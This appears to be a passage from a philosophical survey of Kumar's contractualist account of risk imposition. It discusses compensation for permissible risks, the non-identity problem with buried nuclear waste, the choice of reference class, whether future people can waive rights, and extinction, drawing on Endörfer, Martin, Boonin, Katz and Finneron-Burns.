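A permissible risk can still end in a serious injury. Kumar's example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who does not fly but lives under a flight path. In Endörfer's version (*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, 2025), debris falls from an aircraft and Jeb loses his left arm. Each of ten million people in his situation has a one in a million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so we expect about ten victims. Kumar thinks an acceptable principle would permit flying but require due care and give anyone injured a claim to compensation. Jeb would have this claim even though nobody had wronged him.

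Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain the victim's claim to compensation. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. A promise to pay that amount to each victim is worth 50 cents in advance to each person at risk. If we judge only by prospects, the promise is no better than an immediate payment of 50 cents, and worse than a payment of one dollar. But if Jeb received the dollar and then lost his arm, it would be callous to tell him that he had already been compensated.

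Risk-averse people may prefer the promise, but Endörfer replies that a larger advance payment could overcome this preference. Kumar has also written that we have a general duty to help people when doing so is only a small burden, whether or not anyone has wronged them. Endörfer argues that this leads to a dilemma. If the duty only requires us to get Jeb to a hospital, the view is still callous. If it requires us to make up for his whole loss, ex post contractualists can rely on the same duty to permit flying, and their view no longer looks too restrictive.

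This second part of the dilemma works only for losses that we can compensate. No payment could compensate someone killed by the debris, so the ex post view would still have trouble permitting activities that we expect to kill people. The first part is more damaging to Kumar, but he could respond that not all objections concern people's prospects. Endörfer reports that Kumar also recognises objections to what it means to permit a kind of conduct, whatever its consequences. People under the flight path might object in this way to a principle that lets others benefit from endangering them and then abandon them when they are hurt. But then discounting harms by their likelihood would not be enough to determine which risks we may impose, or on what terms.

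### Other explanations of harmless wrongs

Philosophers call a risk that does not lead to harm a "pure" risk. Some argue that imposing one can be wrong because the person at risk still loses something. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks that a risk can reduce someone's autonomy by taking away safe options. While a driver is speeding towards you, for example, the street is not a safe place to teach your child to ride a bicycle, even if you do not know it. Others hold that the risk is itself a harm. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* points out that tort law compensates people only for a foreseeable loss or harm, so many more acts would call for compensation if risks counted as harms.

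*What's Wrong with Risk?* (2019) argues that neither explanation works if the world is deterministic. If it was already settled that the car would miss you, it is unclear what harm the risk did or what safe option you lost. Kumar avoids this difficulty because he defines risk by the available evidence. On his view, the driver put you at risk because she could not have known that she would miss you. For the same reason, he could not simply adopt Steuwer's proposal to discount by objective chances. Under that proposal, you would have no complaint if the objective chance that the car would hit you was zero.

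Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, offers a simpler explanation. In her opening case, Bill plays Russian roulette with Joe's life, and Joe survives. She holds that Bill acts wrongly in risking Joe's death because killing Joe would be wrong. Kumar reverses this explanation, treating wrongful harming as wrongful risking that has turned out badly. Maheshwari's explanation fits Russian roulette well, but flying over Jeb's farm may be permissible even though deliberately dropping debris on him would be wrong. She therefore still needs a way to distinguish permissible risks from wrongful ones. Kumar's comparison of objections is meant to do this, although the result depends on how we describe the people at risk.

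## Whether future people can complain of risks taken now

"Risking Future Generations" (2018) combines Kumar's accounts of types and of risk and applies them to the Risky Policy, in which an earthquake many centuries from now causes buried nuclear waste to kill thousands of people. He thinks the community that adopts this policy treats later people much as the speeding driver treats the child on her bicycle. It endangers them for a small benefit, so in his view it wrongs them, and they have a complaint, even if the earthquake never comes. Kumar returned to contractualism in "Contractualism, interpersonal and intergenerational" (2025), written for *The Oxford Handbook of Intergenerational Ethics*, which begins by noting that many people find the theory attractive as an account of what the living owe one another.

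The comparison with the driver seems to fail because the driver could have injured a child who would otherwise have been fine, whereas the people killed by the waste would never have existed under the safe policy. This seems to imply that the policy did not put them at risk, but Kumar thinks that inference rests on a misunderstanding of what a risk is.

### Putting people at risk before they exist

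Kumar gives the example of a couple who learn that they must take a drug for at least six months before conceiving, or their child may have a genetic mutation associated with severe birth defects. They ignore the advice, and their child is healthy. In Kumar's view, they still put their child at risk and were lucky, because risk is relative to someone's evidence, in this case what the parents knew when they conceived. This holds even if there is good evidence that the child carries none of the mutations that could have caused the defects.

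An estimate of risk also needs a reference class, the group in which we count how often something happens. To find his chance of going bald before fifty, Kumar might take men of a certain age, ethnicity and socio-economic status and see what proportion of them go bald before then. Many other classes are possible, and the right one depends on why he wants to know. A class defined by every relevant fact about the universe would be no use to him. To discuss whether someone was justified in imposing a risk, both she and anyone judging her must be able to tell how large the risk is.

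We can therefore say that highway driving puts a person at some risk even if we don't know whether she is, for example, a left-handed musician. Kumar argues that the Risky Policy likewise puts "people who will live in the further future" at risk, whoever they turn out to be.

The example of the couple gives this less support than it first appears to. If they had waited six months, they would have had a different child, so their healthy child also owes his existence to their choice. Anyone who doubts that the Risky Policy put its victims at risk can equally doubt that the couple put their child at risk. The example does show that we readily talk about risks to "our child" without asking which child it will be.

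### Why later people could reject the policy

The policy may put later people at risk, but it wrongs them only if they could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. Kumar divides this judgement into two steps.

1. We ask whether the principle makes it likely that someone at a given standpoint will bear a serious burden. Dying at 40 is such a burden, and we can see this without asking how that person would otherwise have fared. Anyone at the standpoint therefore has a reason to want to reject the principle.
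2. We ask whether an alternative principle would avoid burdening anyone to a comparable extent. Requiring the safe policy would cost people now alive only a somewhat higher standard of living, so the principle that permits the risky one fails.

The second step compares what the two principles mean for people at each standpoint, rather than two possible lives of the same person.

The particular people born later fit the description "person living in the further future", and each can claim that the community wronged her. Boonin requires a solution to the non-identity problem to be at least as plausible as the conclusion it is meant to avoid. Kumar thinks his argument meets this requirement because it only extends what contractualists already say about ordinary risks.

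### How much depends on the reference class

Kumar gives no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Buried waste has a 1 per cent chance of leaking. A leak would kill 10,000 of the 10 million people living in the country at the time, and each victim would lose 40 years of life. The table shows how much life each person can expect to lose, depending on the reference class. The last row assumes a hundred generations of 10 million people each in the further future, only one of which faces a possible leak.

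| Reference class | Number of people | Each person's chance of being killed | Expected loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people a leak would kill | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 146 days |
| Everyone in the country at the time | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 3.5 hours |
| Everyone in the further future | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 2 minutes |

The expected number of deaths is 100 in every row, but contractualists do not add up different people's complaints, so only the loss per person matters. Suppose the higher standard of living is worth as much to each person now alive as ten extra days of life. This benefit outweighs a complaint about losing 3.5 hours but not one about losing 146 days, so the same policy is permissible under one description and wrong under another.

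Kumar's own class, everyone who will live in the further future, gives the weakest complaint of the three, and that complaint weakens the longer humanity lasts. His requirement that the class rest on what people can know may allow a narrower one. If the 10,000 all live in the valley where the waste is buried, the community can foresee this when it picks the site, and it should consider the standpoint of someone living there. But if the wind could carry the radiation to anyone in the country, the community has no narrower class to use, and the strongest complaint is a loss of about 3.5 hours. The community could then make its policy easier to justify by choosing a site where the radiation would spread more widely, even though it would expect just as many deaths.

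The choice of class also affects who has a complaint. If the standpoint is "person living in the further future", people on the other side of the world from the waste have been wronged, as well as the people in the valley.

### Martin's reply that no one could have lived in either future

Martin returns to her Medical Program case to consider whether Kumar's ex ante approach could justify using such a broad standpoint. She had objected to the standpoint "future patient" in that case because some patients could receive only the less effective treatment B. But if we cannot tell which treatment would suit a given patient, then for all we know that patient could end up in either programme, so it is reasonable to consider how a future patient would fare under each. Martin allows that choosing B might then wrong the patient even if the patient turns out to benefit from it.

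She argues that nobody is in this position in Depletion, where a community uses up resources at the expense of later generations. There is much we don't know about future people, but we know that none of them could have lived in both the depleted world and the conserved one, so the policy worsens nobody's prospects. If we say that a later person can object because people of her type face a higher risk, we attribute to her a reason that she has "neither ex ante nor ex post".

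Kumar can again reply that later people's objections are non-comparative, so it is enough that people in the risky future might die at 40. But Martin's worry returns when we discount this objection by its likelihood. In Parfit's case, the radiation harms only people born after its release, and an earthquake would probably affect who was conceived afterwards, so most of the victims could not have lived in a future without the leak either. The 1 per cent in the invented case is the chance that the people who fit a certain description will include victims. It is not any particular victim's chance of dying young, since she could exist only if the leak occurred. Kumar would presumably accept this, because he thinks all claims about risk are general in this way, but someone who thinks that a risk must be a risk to a particular person will not.

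### Whether the victims would waive their right

Parfit raised a different objection in 1984. He imagined that his mother had knowingly conceived him with a condition that would shorten his life, when she could easily have waited and had a healthy child. He would not regret her choice. If someone told him that it had given him a right nobody could fulfil, he wrote, "I would waive this right." Waiving a right makes permissible what would otherwise violate it. So if a mother can foresee that her child will waive the right, it seems she may conceive the child.

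Boonin makes the same argument about Wilma's child, Pebbles. In a passage that Kumar (2019) quotes, he adds a case in which you will die unless I give you one of my kidneys. I can promise to give you the kidney and to paint your house, in which case I will keep only the first promise, or I can promise neither and do neither. It does not seem wrong to make both promises, although doing so creates a right that I will violate. Boonin asks why it should be wrong to create such a right when that is the only way to give someone a life worth living.

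Kumar agrees that Pebbles would waive a right to be born sighted, which is partly why he denies that she has one. He thinks she has a different right, which concerns how much weight Wilma gives to the interests of "her future child", and he says that no particular child is in a position to waive it.

Boonin replies that this assumes only X can waive a right governing how someone treats X. One could defend this assumption by claiming that only the holder of a right can waive it, and that only X can hold a right governing the treatment of X. But Kumar cannot make the second claim, because he wants Pebbles, a particular child, to hold a right about how Wilma treats "her child" described in general terms. If Pebbles can hold that right, Boonin sees no reason why she cannot waive it.

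Kumar could accept that Pebbles is able to waive her right and still deny that predicting a waiver is as good as having one. In the same paper, he imagines taking a short cut through your backyard, correctly assuming that you will not mind. He still violates your property right, because the decision was yours. By the same reasoning, Wilma cannot excuse herself by predicting that Pebbles will be glad to be alive. If Pebbles does waive her right years later, that may look more like forgiveness than permission.

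The difficulty with this reply is that someone could have asked you about your backyard, but nobody could have asked Pebbles. When an unconscious patient needs a life-saving operation, we rely on what she would say if we could ask her. Kumar would have to explain why Wilma may not likewise rely on what Pebbles would say.

### Whether the choice was wrong without wronging anyone

Even without a waiver, the victims might be able to accept the choice as justified. Katz, in *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, says contractualists might be trying to explain either what makes an act wrong or what makes it a wrong *to* someone. He agrees with Kumar about the first. If we compare the standpoints of parents and future children, Wilma's choice is wrong whichever child she has. But Katz thinks she wrongs Pebbles only if she could not justify the choice to Pebbles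 herself. In judging that justification, Pebbles can consider everything that matters to her, including that she would not otherwise exist.

Katz illustrates this kind of justification with Clara, who breaks into Esau's house to get medicine that will save her wife's life. Esau is on safari and nobody can reach him. Breaking in would normally wrong him, but he could not reasonably reject Clara's reason for doing it. Pebbles might take a similar view of Wilma's choice. Pebbles wishes she could see, but she also loves Mozart and has a loving mother, and she would have had none of these things if Wilma had waited.

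The philosopher Rivka Weinberg thinks Pebbles would be making a mistake. Weinberg weighs the goods in a life against its burdens, but she does not count existence as a benefit, because nobody is deprived of anything by never existing. Existence therefore should not offset Pebbles's blindness. Katz finds this arbitrary. Pebbles's blindness depends on her existing just as the good things in her life do, so if she can hold Wilma responsible for the blindness, she should also be able to credit Wilma with the good things.

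Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who also defends a contractualist solution, argues more modestly that existence does not automatically outweigh every burden, and that Pebbles could reasonably judge the matter either way. Katz agrees, but he thinks this leaves it unclear whether Wilma wronged Pebbles. If contractualism is only a theory of wronging, it is also unclear whether Wilma acted impermissibly.

In his 2018 paper, Kumar responds to a related argument. Contractualists think we have reason to act justifiably because doing so makes a valuable relationship with other people possible. If the victims of the Risky Policy are glad to exist, they may not blame the community for adopting it, and the choice does not seem to have damaged any relationship with them. The community would then lack the usual reason to avoid wronging people.

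Kumar accepts that the victims cannot wholly regret the choice, but he thinks regret and blame involve different points of view. Someone who regrets a choice looks back on it from her actual life, to which she is attached. To judge whether the choice was permissible, she must consider it as the community faced it, when she was only "a person who will live in the further future". The community was willing to gamble with the lives of such people for a slightly higher standard of living. She can blame it for this disregard even though she is glad to be alive.

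The relationship at stake is what Scanlon calls the moral relationship, which holds between all human beings. Kumar compares it to the relationship between siblings, who are related whatever they do but have a good relationship only if both meet their obligations and care how the other's life goes. He thinks the Risky Policy shows a defective attitude towards persons in general, so it also damages the community's relationship with its own contemporaries. Later people have a special reason to blame the community because its disregard affected their lives.

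This is a good answer to the claim that people cannot blame anyone for a choice they are glad of. Smith, whom the airline turned away because he was black, can be glad that he missed the fatal flight and still blame the airline. It is less clear that Kumar has answered Katz. Anyone can condemn a defective attitude towards persons in general, so the victims' special complaint has to come from how the policy affected their lives. But one of its effects was that they exist, and Katz's question was whether they may count that in its favour. The problem is greater if there is no leak. Kumar says the community has still wronged later people, but the policy has then had no bad effect on them that would give them a better claim to complain than anyone else.

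### If nobody comes to exist

Kumar himself recognises that a choice can be wrong without wronging anybody. Suppose the community adopts the Risky Policy and it turns out that nobody lives in the further future. He thinks the choice was still wrong, because the community had reason to believe there would be people whose interests it should protect. But it has wronged nobody, because nobody ends up fitting the standpoint. Katz gives a parallel in which a man drives home drunk along a road that Bill had thought of taking that night. Bill stayed at home, so the driver acted wrongly without wronging him.

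This makes it harder for Kumar to explain why duties about the future have special authority. He wanted them to take priority because we owe them to particular people. But the community must give this duty full weight before anyone can know whether there will be anyone it is owed to.

Kumar also assumes that a standpoint does not include an interest in existing. He accepts that existing may be good for a person, but denies that she can cite this as a reason for a principle. Without this assumption, later people would have a strong reason to welcome the Risky Policy, since they would not exist without it. He supports the assumption by referring to an argument by Finneron-Burns, which Martin also finds convincing.

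Kumar does not discuss human extinction in the paper, but his assumptions seem to imply that the loss of all later generations would add nothing to the complaints against a policy that risked extinction. Suppose a policy creates a small chance of a disaster that kills everyone several centuries from now. The people alive at the time would lose decades of life, so they would have the same kind of objection as the victims of the waste. But the generations that would have followed them would never exist, so no one would fit their standpoint, and they could not appeal to an interest in existing.

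Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion in "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?", a chapter in a collection on future generations edited by Kumar. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, mean the loss of rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. If she is right, a war that killed everyone would terribly wrong the people it killed. But if everyone freely decided not to have children, contractualists could object only to the suffering this caused existing people.

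Some people under the Risky Policy would die at 40 and could complain about it, whereas a policy that painlessly ensured that nobody lived in the further future would leave nobody to complain. If contractualists considered only future people's complaints, they would have to prefer the second policy, even though everyone in the further future under the Risky Policy would have a life worth living. This further inference is harder to accept. To avoid it, contractualists would have to rely on the reasons that people now alive have for wanting humanity to continue, or on values outside what we owe to each other.
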